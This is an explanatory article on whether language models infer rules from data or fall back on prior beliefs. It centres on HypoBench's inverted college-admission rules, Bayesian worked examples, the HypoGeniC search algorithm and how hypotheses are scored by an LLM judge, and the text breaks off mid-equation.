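# Prior beliefs in language models' hypothesis generation, tested with inverted rules

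## Why a correct hypothesis may not come from the data

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text. Researchers increasingly use them to propose explanations for data. Suppose someone gives a model a few dozen college admission records, each describing an applicant and giving the college's decision, and asks what rule the college follows. The model answers, correctly, that the college admits students with an A in maths and rejects everybody else. It could well have given the same answer with no records at all, because so much of the text it learned from connects good grades with admission. The correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model found the rule in the records.

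The admission example comes from *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 194 datasets for testing how well models explain data. Liu and colleagues also had four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, write hypotheses from a description of the task alone, without any records. On the easiest admission datasets, every model scored above 50% on a measure of how much of the true rule its hypotheses recovered. The same procedure scored below 20% on datasets about voting and personality. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the true rules matched the models' prior beliefs.

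Experimenters who write the rule themselves can also change it. They can keep the records in the same form but have the college admit students with an F in maths instead of an A. A model that infers the rule from the records should then identify F as the grade needed for admission, while one that relies on what it learned in training will still identify A.

*Hypothesis generation* means proposing a rule, in words or as a formula, that explains observed data. It differs from coming up with research ideas, where novelty matters more and there may be nothing to explain. The *ground-truth rule* is the rule the experimenters used to produce the data, and so the correct answer. A model's *prior* is the set of expectations it has from training, before it sees the data. A *matched rule* is a ground-truth rule that agrees with common expectations, such as admission for a grade of A. An *inverted rule*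 is a ground-truth rule the experimenters changed to contradict those expectations, such as admission for a grade of F. Some papers call inverted rules counterintuitive.

A correct answer is much stronger evidence that the model inferred the rule from the records when the rule is inverted than when it is matched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Here the competing hypotheses are that the model inferred the rule from the records and that it recalled the rule. Both predict a correct answer when the rule is matched, so a correct answer undermines neither. When the rule is inverted, a correct answer counts heavily against recall, since hardly anyone would guess that failing maths gets a student into college. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the records,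 given them too little weight, or misunderstood the task.

With real data nobody knows the true rule, but experimenters can still invert it by swapping the labels on the examples, so that every genuine hotel review is marked fake and every fake one genuine. They can also remove the examples. Liu, Yu and He (2024) tried both in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, on tasks that included spotting fake hotel reviews and recognising pneumonia in chest images. To test the effect of removing examples, they had GPT-4o write hypotheses with and without 30 correctly labelled examples in its prompt, then measured how accurately the best hypothesis classified new cases. Over five tasks, accuracy averaged 68.56% with the examples and 68.62% without. This does not prove that GPT-4o ignored the examples, because they may have matched its prior anyway. Examples with swapped labels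 contradict the prior, and Liu, Yu and He found that the prior was hard to override even then.

### Where the idea of changing the rule came from

The method goes back to Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They took 11 tasks and changed a condition that most text takes for granted, but kept the reasoning procedure the same. Addition moved from base 10 to base 9. A made-up programming language matched Python except that it counted list positions from 1. In the card game SET, they inverted the rule for one of the four attributes. Because a model could fail simply by misunderstanding the new condition, they added easy check questions, such as which whole number comes next in base 9. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 mostly scored above chance on the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the originals. In arithmetic, some scores dropped from nearly perfect to nearly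 zero. The models also did better when the altered condition was more common. All of them added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Yet models that did well on the original tasks also tended to do well on the altered ones, and Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting coexist on a continuum. Later work applied the design to models trained by reinforcement learning, and *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reported a fall from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, and Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SciGame*, applied it to altered physics.

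In these early tasks, Wu and colleagues stated the altered condition in the prompt, and the model only had to apply it. Hypothesis generation is very different because the model has to infer the rule. In the admission test, it has some records that conflict with its prior, and we can't call its answer a mistake without knowing how many records should have been enough to outweigh that prior.

### How much a prior should count

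Bayes' rule gives the standard. Write $H_A$ for the rule that admits only students with an A, $H_F$ for the rule that admits only students with an F, and $D$ for the records. Then

$$\frac{P(H_A \mid D)}{P(H_F \mid D)} = \frac{P(H_A)}{P(H_F)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H_A)}{P(D \mid H_F)}.$$

According to Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the records would be under each of the two rules.

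Suppose the odds favour the A rule by an illustrative 95 to 1 before the model reads any records. Suppose also that 10% of the admission decisions are wrong because the experimenters flipped them at random to imitate noisy data. If the model then reads that a student with an F was admitted, that decision has probability 0.9 under the F rule, where it is correct, and 0.1 under the A rule, where it is an error. The record therefore shifts the odds by a factor of 9 towards the F rule, as does a rejected student with an A. Only records on which the two rules disagree shift the odds. A student with a B has no effect, because both rules reject that student.

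With 30% of the labels wrong, the factor shrinks to 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The table shows how the odds change as informative records are added, all of them favoring the F rule.

| Telling records | Odds for the A rule, 10% of labels wrong | Odds for the A rule, 30% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 to 1 | 95 to 1 |
| 1 | 10.6 to 1 | 40.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 | 17.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.13 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
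| 4 | 0.014 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.0016 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.0002 to 1 | 0.59 to 1 |

So three telling records are enough to overturn the prior at the lower noise level, and six at the higher one. If no labels were wrong, one would be enough.

These counts depend little on the invented figure of 95. Each record multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so the number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds. If the prior odds were 9,500 to 1, a hundred times more lopsided, the counts would rise from three to five and from six to eleven.

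Noise also produces records that favour the A rule, and each of those cancels one that favours the F rule, so the result depends on the surplus. Only records of students with an A or an F help distinguish the two rules. Among 30 such records with 30% of the labels wrong, about 21 are expected to favour the F rule and 9 the A rule. That surplus of 12 leaves the odds at roughly 270 to 1 for the F rule. But if the five letter grades are equally common, only about 12 records in 30 concern a student with an A or an F. The expected surplus is then just under five, which is too small to make the F rule more likely, and a good reasoner could see all 30 records and still answer A. With 10% of the labels wrong, the same 30 records would be more than enough.

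A model can reasonably have a prior. If it reads about one rejected student with an A and still proposes the A rule, it is reasoning consistently with Bayes' rule, and for most colleges it would be right. But the model makes an error if it still favors the A rule after dozens of examples that clearly contradict it.

### Whether models move by the right amount

Several groups have compared models' updates with Bayes' rule, usually on material much simpler than admission records. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) tested how models predict flips of a biased coin. The models started with skewed expectations about coins, but once they saw flips, their predictions shifted roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the remaining error came from those initial expectations. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that every model tested updated its beliefs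 too little. Larger models were more consistent with the rule, with a correlation of 0.906 between consistency and the logarithm of model size.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, fed seven models sequences of 100 flips, one flip at a time, and asked for a prediction after each. For someone who starts with no opinion about the coin, the correct estimate of the chance of heads has a simple form:

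$$\frac{1 + \text{heads so far}}{2 + \text{flips so far}}.$$

After 8 heads in 10 flips, Bayes' rule with a uniform prior estimates the probability of heads at 0.75. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

The studies disagree on whether large models update too little or too much, and the answer may well depend on the material. Their results also don't transfer easily to the admission test. The prior for a coin is fairly weak, because the claim that coins land heads isn't repeated across masses of text, as claims about grades and college are. The models in BayesBench, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with at most 70 billion parameters, are also much less capable than those in use at the end of 2026. Still, the coin experiments make it plausible that a model can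 update sensibly and end up wrong because it started with the wrong prior.

Wu and colleagues found a little evidence that adding examples has limits. When they put up to 16 worked examples of addition in GPT-4's prompt, the gap between base 10 and the other bases narrowed, but it remained substantial for bases 9, 11 and 16, and the improvement levelled off as the number of examples approached 16.

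### When the right rule never comes up

The calculation above assumed that both rules were under consideration. Bayes' rule only divides credence among the hypotheses it starts with. If the F rule has a prior probability of zero, no number of failing students admitted to college will raise it, since zero times anything is zero. Even if a language model doesn't consider the F rule impossible, it can exclude the rule by listing five others when asked for five hypotheses. The records then cannot count in favour of the F rule, because nobody compares the rule with them.

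A model might therefore recognise the inverted rule as the better one if shown both, and still fail the test. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, found something close to this with a number game from psychology. A program uses an unknown rule to produce whole numbers up to 100, say 2, 16 and 4, and the player judges which other numbers it might produce. Both "even numbers" and "powers of two" fit these three, but the range contains 50 even numbers and only 7 powers of two. If the program picks at random from its set, each number is 50/7 (about 7) times as probable under the narrower rule, and the three together are about 364 times as probable. It would be a suspicious coincidence for a program that produces even numbers to pick only powers of two, and people tend to prefer the narrower rule.

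Padmanabhan and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o, on the game and worked out which rule best fitted their yes-or-no answers. With a plain prompt, they found no strong evidence of the human preference. Missing knowledge about the numbers did not explain this. They then listed the properties of each number in the prompt (64 is even, a perfect square, a power of two, and so on), which in effect gave the model the candidate rules. The models began to favour the narrower rule, and GPT-4o came close to matching human judgements. The models seem to have been able to weigh the rules reasonably well once they had them. The experiment is indirect because no model had to write down a hypothesis, and the list of properties may have helped in ways other than supplying candidate rules.

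*Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) comes closer to testing actual hypothesis generation. It used language models to write candidate rules as small programs, in a task where some of the evidence was unreliable, and compared the results with children's behaviour. The models coped well with the unreliable evidence, but they proposed a fairly narrow range of rules and focused on simple ones, which also made them efficient. A preference for simple rules could keep a model from ever proposing a complicated ground-truth rule. In the admission test, however, "admit students with an F in maths" is exactly as simple as "admit students with an A in maths". If a model never proposes the F rule, a preference for simplicity doesn't explain why, but the model's expectations about grades probably do.

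## How the inverted-rule test is built and scored

To test whether a model will propose the F rule, experimenters have to choose which records it reads and what counts as a correct answer. Liu and colleagues did this in HypoBench for college admission, the only one of their five synthetic tasks with inverted rules.

### From a rule to a set of records

Each record lists facts about one applicant. In the datasets with five features, these are the maths grade, the English grade, the number of publications, strong extracurricular activities and recommendation letters. A decision tree then determines whether the college admits the applicant. The tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. The simplest tree has one question, such as whether the applicant has an A in maths. A tree of depth 2 has up to two questions in a row, so it can express a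 rule like "admit applicants who have an A in maths and at least one publication".

Liu and colleagues started from a base configuration and made it harder in four ways, with three levels of each.

| What varies | Base | Harder levels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 1 | 5, 10, 15 |
| Depth of the tree | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Noise (share of labels flipped at random) | 0% | 10%, 20%, 30% |
| Distractors (features with no effect on the decision) | 0 | 3, 6, 10 |

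Each of the 13 configurations has a counterpart with an inverted rule, which makes 26 datasets. According to the project's web page, ChicagoHAI's *Datasets and Tasks in HypoBench*, they contain 7,800 records, an average of 300 each.

Because the datasets come in pairs, one can calculate an *inversion gap* at every level of difficulty by subtracting the score on the inverted rule from the score on the matched rule of the same form. Noise should widen this gap even for a perfect reasoner, because overturning a wrong prior takes more records when they are noisy, while noise does little harm when the prior already favours the right answer. So a larger gap at 30% noise isn't in itself a sign of bad reasoning.

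A model's prior can also lead it to propose distractors, which are variables that don't affect the outcome. In Liu and colleagues' example, the true rule depends only on the maths grade, and the distractors are extracurricular activities and legacy status, which usually means having a relative who attended the college. Most people would expect a college to care about both, so a model that relies on its prior may propose a distractor even when the maths rule matches that prior. A newer benchmark, OpenHypBench, has a harder kind of distractor. According to *Searching for What Matters* (2026), its decoys can correlate with the true causes without affecting the outcome themselves, so a model might propose one because of the data rather than its prior.

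The voting and personality tasks in HypoBench are poorly suited to an inverted test. Liu and colleagues labelled those datasets with a logistic regression, a formula that adds up a weight for each phrase in a tweet, and they drew the weights at random between −5 and 5. Support for universal healthcare could therefore count for or against a Democratic vote. Such a rule agrees with common expectations in some places and contradicts them in others, so there is no matched version to invert. The random weights probably also explain much of why models did so badly on these tasks in *zero-shot generation*, where they wrote hypotheses from the task description alone.

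### How HypoGeniC searches for a rule

In the inverted test, the models did not simply read all the records and answer. Liu and colleagues ran them inside HypoGeniC, an algorithm that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*. With the settings for a bank of 20 hypotheses, it works like this:

1. The model reads ten labelled records and writes a first set of hypotheses, which go into the bank.
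2. The algorithm takes one training record and selects the ten hypotheses with the highest rewards. The model predicts the record's label ten times, using one hypothesis each time, and the algorithm updates the rewards.
3. If enough of the hypotheses led to a wrong prediction, the record goes into a pool of wrong examples. The number required rises as training goes on, so the bank changes often at first and less often later.
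4. When the pool contains ten records, the model reads them and writes five new hypotheses. The algorithm empties the pool and keeps the 20 hypotheses with the highest rewards.

Liu and colleagues ran steps 2 to 4 once through 200 training records. The reward of hypothesis $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{(x_j,\,y_j)\in S_i} I(y_j=\hat{y}_j) \;+\; \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{|S_i|}}.$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of records on which the algorithm has tested the hypothesis, $y_j$ is a record's true label, and $\hat{y}_j$ is the predicted one. $I$ equals 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if they don't, $t$ is the training step, and Zhou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. The first term is the hypothesis's accuracy so far, and the second is a bonus that shrinks as the hypothesis is tested more.

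The formula comes from work on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose between the slot machine that has paid best so far and machines he has hardly tried. Suppose that at step 50 an old hypothesis has predicted 32 of 40 records correctly. Its accuracy is 0.80 and its bonus is 0.16 (with natural logarithms), so its reward is 0.96. A newer hypothesis with 7 correct predictions out of 10 has an accuracy of 0.70 and a bonus of 0.31, so its reward is 1.01. The algorithm ranks the newer hypothesis higher, but it will lose that place if further tests go badly.

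The pool of wrong examples matters most when the rule is inverted. Suppose the college admits only students with an F in maths, the five grades are equally common, there is no noise, and the bank contains only versions of the A rule. The A rule correctly predicts that students with a B, C or D are rejected, so it's right 60% of the time. It's wrong about every student with an A or an F, and only those students enter the pool. When the model next writes hypotheses, it is given ten records in which every student with an A was rejected and every student with an F was admitted. All ten help to tell the two rules apart, unlike most records in an ordinary sample, so a reasonable prior wouldn't justify writing the A rule again.

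With 30% of the labels wrong, the pool distinguishes the two rules less clearly. The A rule now also fails on students with a B, C or D who are wrongly labelled as admitted, and they make up about four of every ten records in the pool. The other six support the F rule, and their evidence is barely enough to overturn the earlier prior of 95 to 1 if the reasoner treats the pool as an ordinary sample. The full set of 200 training records contains far more evidence, but the model never reads them all together when it writes hypotheses.

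The rewards make up for this if the model proposes the right rule. At 30% noise, the F rule predicts 70% of the labels correctly and the A rule 54%, so over dozens of tests the F rule should rank first in the bank. HypoGeniC thus does much of the weighing of hypotheses by counting correct predictions, while the model proposes them. A model that fails an inverted test under this algorithm most likely never proposed the right rule.

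The model also makes the predictions, which gives it one other way to fail. In a task where customers always bought shoes that matched their shirts, Zhou and colleagues found that Mixtral, an open-weight model, wrote the correct rule and then sometimes picked a random colour for "variety". A model might similarly be reluctant to admit failing students, which would lower the correct rule's reward. For a simple rule this shouldn't matter much. With no noise and equally common grades, the F rule would still predict 80% of the labels correctly if the model refused to admit any student with an F, compared with 60% for the A rule.

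The later steps help more on some tasks than on others. Zhou and colleagues compared the full algorithm with a version that stopped after the first set of hypotheses. Updating the bank raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on the shoe task, where two of the three models already scored 100% without it. It raised accuracy by 5.8 points on fake hotel reviews, 8.1 on headlines and 7 on tweets. But they had picked tasks for which a model was unlikely to know the answer beforehand, so these figures are weak evidence of how well updating works against a strong prior.

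### What the score counts

Each run ends with a bank of up to 20 hypotheses to compare with the ground-truth rule. Liu and colleagues based their score on an earlier benchmark, DiscoveryBench. *Agentics 2.0* (2026) describes a DiscoveryBench hypothesis as a statement that certain variables have a certain relationship in a certain context. HypoBench scores the variables and the relationship.

Let $Z$ be the set of features that really affect admission and $\hat{Z}$ the set that the model's hypotheses mention. The *feature discovery rate* (FDR) is the share of the true features that the model found:

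$$\text{FDR} = \frac{|\hat{Z}\cap Z|}{|Z|}.$$

*Relationship correctness* (RC) is the average rating of how well the hypotheses describe the effect of those features:

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{|\hat{Z}\cap Z|}\sum_{z_i\in \hat{Z}\cap Z} M_r(z_i,\hat{f},f).$$

$M_r$ is a rating from 0 to 1, $\hat{f}$ stands for the relationships in the hypotheses and $f$ for the true ones. The *hypothesis discovery rate* (HDR) is the product of the two, and the number of features found cancels out:

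$$\text{HDR} = \text{FDR}\cdot\text{RC} = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z_i\in \hat{Z}\cap Z} M_r(z_i,\hat{f},f).$$

In other words, one adds up the ratings and divides by the number of true features. A feature adds nothing if the model missed it, and also adds nothing if the model got its effect backwards. Suppose five features affect admission:

| What the hypotheses contain | FDR | RC | HDR |
|---|---|---|---|
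| All five features, two effects right and three reversed | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Two features, both effects right | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Four features, each effect half right | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the rule is inverted, the model in the top row looks heavily influenced by its prior, because it found every feature but described three of them the way most people would expect. The model in the second row overlooked three features, but every claim it made went against common expectations. Both models have an HDR of 0.4, and if both scored 1 on the matched rule, both would have an inversion gap of 0.6. For the inverted datasets, Liu and colleagues report HDR but not FDR and RC separately, so a reader can't tell which of these mistakes the models made.

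Errors may come more from wrong effects than from missed features. Across all the synthetic tasks, GPT-4o-mini with HypoGeniC averaged 0.95 on FDR and only 0.48 on RC. A high FDR is fairly easy to get. HDR measures recall, so false hypotheses don't lower the score, and the model has 20 attempts. Admission records also list the features, so the model could mention every one and reach an FDR of 1. Its prior would then supply mostly correct effects for a matched rule and mostly wrong ones for an inverted rule.

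Another problem is that 20 attempts could produce a bank containing both the A rule and the F rule, and the definition of HDR doesn't specify which should count. If the better match counts, a model that proposes both gets full marks without deciding between them.

HypoBench also includes a measure that does penalise false hypotheses, which Liu and colleagues call *practical utility*. A model uses the hypotheses to predict the labels of new records, and the score is its accuracy. The score has to be compared with a baseline, because a false hypothesis can still give the right label for most records. If the college admits only students with an F and the grades are equally common, the A rule is right for 60% of applicants, but predicting that the college rejects everybody is right for 80%.

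### How the judge decides

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o as an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's answers. For each pair of true and generated hypotheses, it judged whether the generated one mentioned the right feature and whether it described that feature's effect correctly.

For FDR, the judge decides whether the two hypotheses share any input variable, and it must ignore directions, thresholds and specific values. A hypothesis that the college admits students with high maths scores therefore matches one that the college rejects them. For RC, the judge gives a rating of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, with 0 for a clear contradiction. One worked example in the judge's instructions is almost exactly the inverted test. The true rule admits students with an A in maths, the generated one admits students with an F, and the rating is 0. So a model that proposes only the A rule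 when the F rule is true should have an FDR of 1, an RC of 0 and an HDR of 0.

When a rule has several conditions, missing one can lower RC, although FDR is supposed to measure missed features. Suppose the college admits students who have an A in maths and at least two publications, and the model's hypothesis includes only the maths grade. The judge counts a match for FDR because the two hypotheses share a variable, but the instructions give an RC of 0.5 because the model's hypothesis includes only one of the two conditions. For deeper trees, then, even separate figures for FDR and RC wouldn't fully distinguish a missed feature from a reversed effect. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, for example, had an FDR of 1.00 and an RC of 0.25 on an admission dataset of depth 4. A model that gives one of four conditions correctly would get that RC, but so could one that describes all four vaguely.

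Some true statements also fit the scale badly. If the college admits only students with an F in maths, the statement "the college rejects students with an A in maths" is true. It describes a surprising pattern in the records and goes against the model's prior, but it doesn't specify who gets in. None of the worked examples in the instructions covers this case, and several different ratings would be defensible.

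To check the judge, Liu and colleagues drew 100 pairs of hypotheses from their evaluation logs, spread across tasks and score ranges. Two people scored the pairs without seeing the judge's scores. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| | Two people | Judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| FDR, kappa | 0.80 | 0.71 |
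| FDR, same answer | 92.0% | 89.1% |
| RC, weighted kappa | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| RC, within one step of the scale | 97.1% | 78.1% |

The judge is nearly as good as a person at deciding whether two hypotheses share a feature. It is clearly worse at rating relationships, where it differed from human ratings by at least two steps (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) in about 22% of cases. This weakness matters because a model that relies on its prior will lose points mostly on relationships.

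Liu and colleagues give no separate result for the inverted datasets, and the sample was probably too small for one. If a fifth of the pairs came from college admission and half of those from inverted rules, there would be only ten inverted pairs. A separate check would be useful because GPT-4o also has a prior about college admission. It might reject a correct hypothesis that failing students get in as absurd, which would inflate the inversion gap. It might also overlook the odd detail and accept the A rule as correct, which would shrink the gap. Errors that were equally common on matched and inverted rules would distort the gap less, but nobody has shown that they are. For the simplest rules, the experimenters could avoid using a judge by asking the model which grades lead to admission and comparing its answer with the tree.

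### Swapping a value or swapping the labels

Experimenters can invert a rule in two ways. Liu and colleagues' example is a *value swap*, which replaces an A in the condition with an F. In a *label swap*, experimenters keep the condition and exchange the outcomes, so the college rejects students with an A and admits everyone else. Liu, Yu and He used a label swap on hotel reviews.

For a feature with only two values, both operations give the same rule. For example, a college that admitted only legacy applicants now admits only non-legacy applicants. The operations give different rules for a maths grade, which has five values. The table compares the results for equally common grades and for an invented but more realistic college where 30% of applicants have an A and 5% an F.

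| Rule | Admitted, equal grades | Admitted, 30% A and 5% F | Records that contradict the A rule, equal grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched: admit A, reject the rest | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| Value swap: admit F, reject the rest | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| Label swap: reject A, admit the rest | 80% | 70% | 100% |

After a label swap, every record contradicts the A rule. The records still fall into the same two groups, with only the names of the outcomes exchanged, so the pattern is just as easy to detect for someone with no expectations. A value swap changes the groups themselves, which can make the inverted rule harder to find for a reason unrelated to priors. At the more lifelike college, ten randomly chosen records have a 60% chance of including no student with an F, in which case a model that reads them first would see ten rejections and no admissions. Under the matched rule, the chance that the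 first ten records include no student with an A is only 3%.

The pool of wrong examples would also be lopsided, with about six rejected students with an A for every admitted student with an F. A model could therefore conclude that an A hurts an applicant before it discovers that an F helps, and some of the inversion gap would then come from the rarity of failing students. Liu and colleagues don't report how common each grade is or how many applicants the college admits under each rule, so it isn't possible to tell whether this imbalance affected their results. If the grades were equally common, it didn't affect the simple maths rule.

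One way around the problem is to keep the matched dataset and swap the letters A and F in the finished records. The college then admits as many applicants as before, and the groups stay the same size. A newer test also edits the observations instead of the labels. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) describes a dataset of wildlife photographs and an accompanying table, in which the researchers reversed five well-known ecological relationships by changing dates, coordinates and species information. A system that relied on its prior would still report that fungi peak in autumn. Changing dates doesn't add or remove observations, so the fungi don't become rarer. But the researchers didn't change the photographs, and a picture of a mushroom among fallen leaves is evidence about the season. A system that reports the autumn peak may therefore have relied on the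 photographs over the table.

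## What models did when the admission rules were inverted

Liu and colleagues tested four models that were current in 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o-mini, Qwen-2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The last, called DeepSeek here, is a Llama model that its developers trained to reason step by step before answering.

### How much the models could guess

In zero-shot generation, the models had guessed much of the easiest admission rules but very little of the random rules about elections and personality. All four also had a hypothesis discovery rate (HDR) above 50% on the easiest shoe-sales datasets, where many people would guess that customers buy shoes to match their clothes. The zero-shot score therefore measures how well a model's prior fits the rule the experimenters happened to choose.

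Priors often fit real data too, so inverting a rule can make them worse than guessing. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* used a language model's expectations to predict the correlation between two variables for 2,096 real-world pairs, and the predicted sign was right for 78.8% of them. Randomizing the signs of the correlations would reduce that accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing, while reversing them all would reduce it to about 21%.

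The models did better when they could read records. With HypoGeniC, Llama and DeepSeek fully recovered the easiest matched admission rule. DeepSeek's average HDR across all the synthetic datasets rose from 0.14 in zero-shot generation to 0.44 with HypoGeniC, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.21 to 0.46.

### Scores on the inverted rules

Liu and colleagues then ran HypoGeniC on the inverted version of each admission dataset. When the rule was simple (one or five features, or a decision tree of depth 1 or 2), every model except GPT-4o-mini still recovered it. This is good evidence that the other three could learn from the records.

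GPT-4o-mini's failure is harder to explain. It had the highest average HDR of the four models across all the synthetic datasets, so it wasn't weak at this kind of work. But unlike some of the others, it didn't get a perfect score on the easiest matched admission rule, so some of its trouble with the simple inverted rules may have had nothing to do with inversion.

As the inverted rules became more complex, all four models performed poorly, and their average HDR fell below 15%. DeepSeek was the most robust. Qwen was the most affected by noise and distractors, and its HDR dropped to 0% when the records contained many distractors.

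Distractors may be especially harmful when the rule is inverted, because a model that finds the F rule implausible can propose a distractor instead. This could explain Qwen's result, but so could chance. HypoBench has just one inverted dataset for each level of difficulty, and the distractor datasets appear to have only one feature that matters. If so, a score of 0% means that a single list of hypotheses either missed that feature or got its effect wrong.

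### Separating inversion from complexity

Complex rules are hard to find even when they match expectations, so an average below 15% is weaker evidence that priors mislead models than it seems. Liu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which read all the training records at once. On what seem to be the matched admission datasets, its HDR was 1.00 at depth 2, 0.45 at depth 3 and 0.25 at depth 4. With HypoGeniC, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.30 at depth 3.

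Scores also fall with complexity when a prior can neither help nor mislead. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave models some observations and an incomplete family tree of concepts with invented names such as "wumpus", then asked them to propose the missing facts. For example, if the tree already classified rats and squirrels as rodents, "all rodents are mammals" would be a better explanation than separate claims about rats and squirrels. When one fact was missing from a single-level tree, every model they tested this way was more than 80% accurate. With several facts missing, accuracy fell from above 80% on one-level trees to below 50% on two-level trees for every model except GPT-4o.

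The evidence about priors is therefore the extra fall under inversion. Write $M$ for the matched score, $I$ for the inverted score and $G = M - I$ for the inversion gap. Then

$$I_{\text{simple}} - I_{\text{complex}} = (M_{\text{simple}} - M_{\text{complex}}) + (G_{\text{complex}} - G_{\text{simple}}).$$

The left side is the total fall in score on inverted rules. The first term on the right is the fall caused by complexity, and the second is the growth of the gap between matched and inverted scores. Suppose a model scores 100% on both simple rules, 40% on the complex matched rule and 15% on the complex inverted rule. Its inverted score has fallen by 85 points, but its matched score also fell by 60, so only the other 25 points are evidence that the prior did harm.

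That last term is hard to quantify. Across all the synthetic datasets, the best of the four models scored 38.8% on the deepest trees. That is about 24 points above the 15% ceiling for the complex inverted rules, but it compares the best model with an average of four. The 38.8% may also include some inverted datasets, in which case it understates the score for matched rules. Liu and colleagues plotted both versions side by side and concluded that priors have the most effect under challenging conditions. Their results do support a gap between the two versions.

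The gap could plausibly grow because the model sees so few records for each endpoint when it writes hypotheses. A tree of depth 4 can have 16 endpoints, so 200 training records would give each endpoint about 12 on average, but HypoGeniC shows the model only ten records at a time, less than one per endpoint. The model then has to fill in most of the rule from what it expects, which would often be correct for a matched rule. But the gap can't be larger than the matched score, so it can also shrink on very hard rules because the model does badly on both versions.

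These results cover only one subject. College admission is a good first test because the expectation about grades is strong, but the gap could be much smaller where expectations are weaker. Liu and colleagues also used only HypoGeniC on the inverted rules, so the results don't show whether another method would have narrowed or widened the inversion gap. The choice of method made a large difference over all the synthetic datasets, where the four models averaged between 0.41 and 0.46 with HypoGeniC but between 0.18 and 0.21 with a method that repeatedly revised its hypotheses after wrong predictions.

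The missing breakdown of HDR is a bigger problem, because a reversed effect is much better evidence of a misleading prior than an overlooked feature is. Across all the synthetic datasets, the other three models resembled GPT-4o-mini. With HypoGeniC, they found at least 93% of the true features but averaged no more than 0.45 for describing the effects. If the inverted admission datasets followed the same pattern, most of the points the models lost were for describing effects incorrectly.

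### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Liu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek did best on the complex inverted rules because of its "thinking mode". Working through the records before answering might reveal conflicts with the model's prior beliefs. The comparison with Llama makes this explanation more believable because the two models come from the same family.

But DeepSeek also had the lowest average zero-shot score of the four, at 0.14, so its priors about these tasks may have been weaker or fitted the rules less well, leaving it less to overcome. Its lead on inverted rules is therefore weak evidence that reasoning overcame the prior. Liu and colleagues also attribute DeepSeek's sensitivity to noise to its thinking mode. Its HDR over the synthetic datasets fell from 93.8% at the easiest level to 40.0% with noisy labels, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 75.0% to 36.2%. The two models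 ended up close together, so DeepSeek's larger fall mostly reflects its higher starting point and is weak evidence that reasoning made it more sensitive to noise.

*Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning could make models worse at inferring the rules of games. The researchers showed eight models transcripts of chess, poker, dice and blackjack, and asked them to infer the rules. Each game mixed normal rules with hidden special ones. In chess, four kinds of piece moved in familiar ways and four in ways the researchers had made up, such as any distance in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. Four of the eight models reasoned at length before answering.

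Most models were over 90% accurate on the normal rules. On the made-up chess move just described, models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored 55% to 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. Jin and colleagues found similar differences in the other games.

Some special rules contradict a model's likely prior beliefs. In one version of blackjack, a hand with a prime total wins even if it exceeds 21, a total that would normally lose. In a poker example, o3 proposed that ties are settled "exactly as in standard Texas Hold'em", although the hidden rule was that the highest card wins. The model seems to have completed its answer with a familiar rule.

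Most failures, however, were of another kind. Jin and colleagues sorted the errors in three models' reasoning. The largest group in every game, between 40% and 61% of the failures, came from doing arithmetic where it made no sense, such as treating card suits or chess pieces as numbers. These models were inventing complicated new rules more than falling back on the normal ones.

Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of how reasoning can go wrong. Let $e_k$ be the difference between the model's belief and the truth after step $k$. Their assumptions imply

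$$e_k = (1-\gamma_k\alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} + \gamma_k\varepsilon_k.$$

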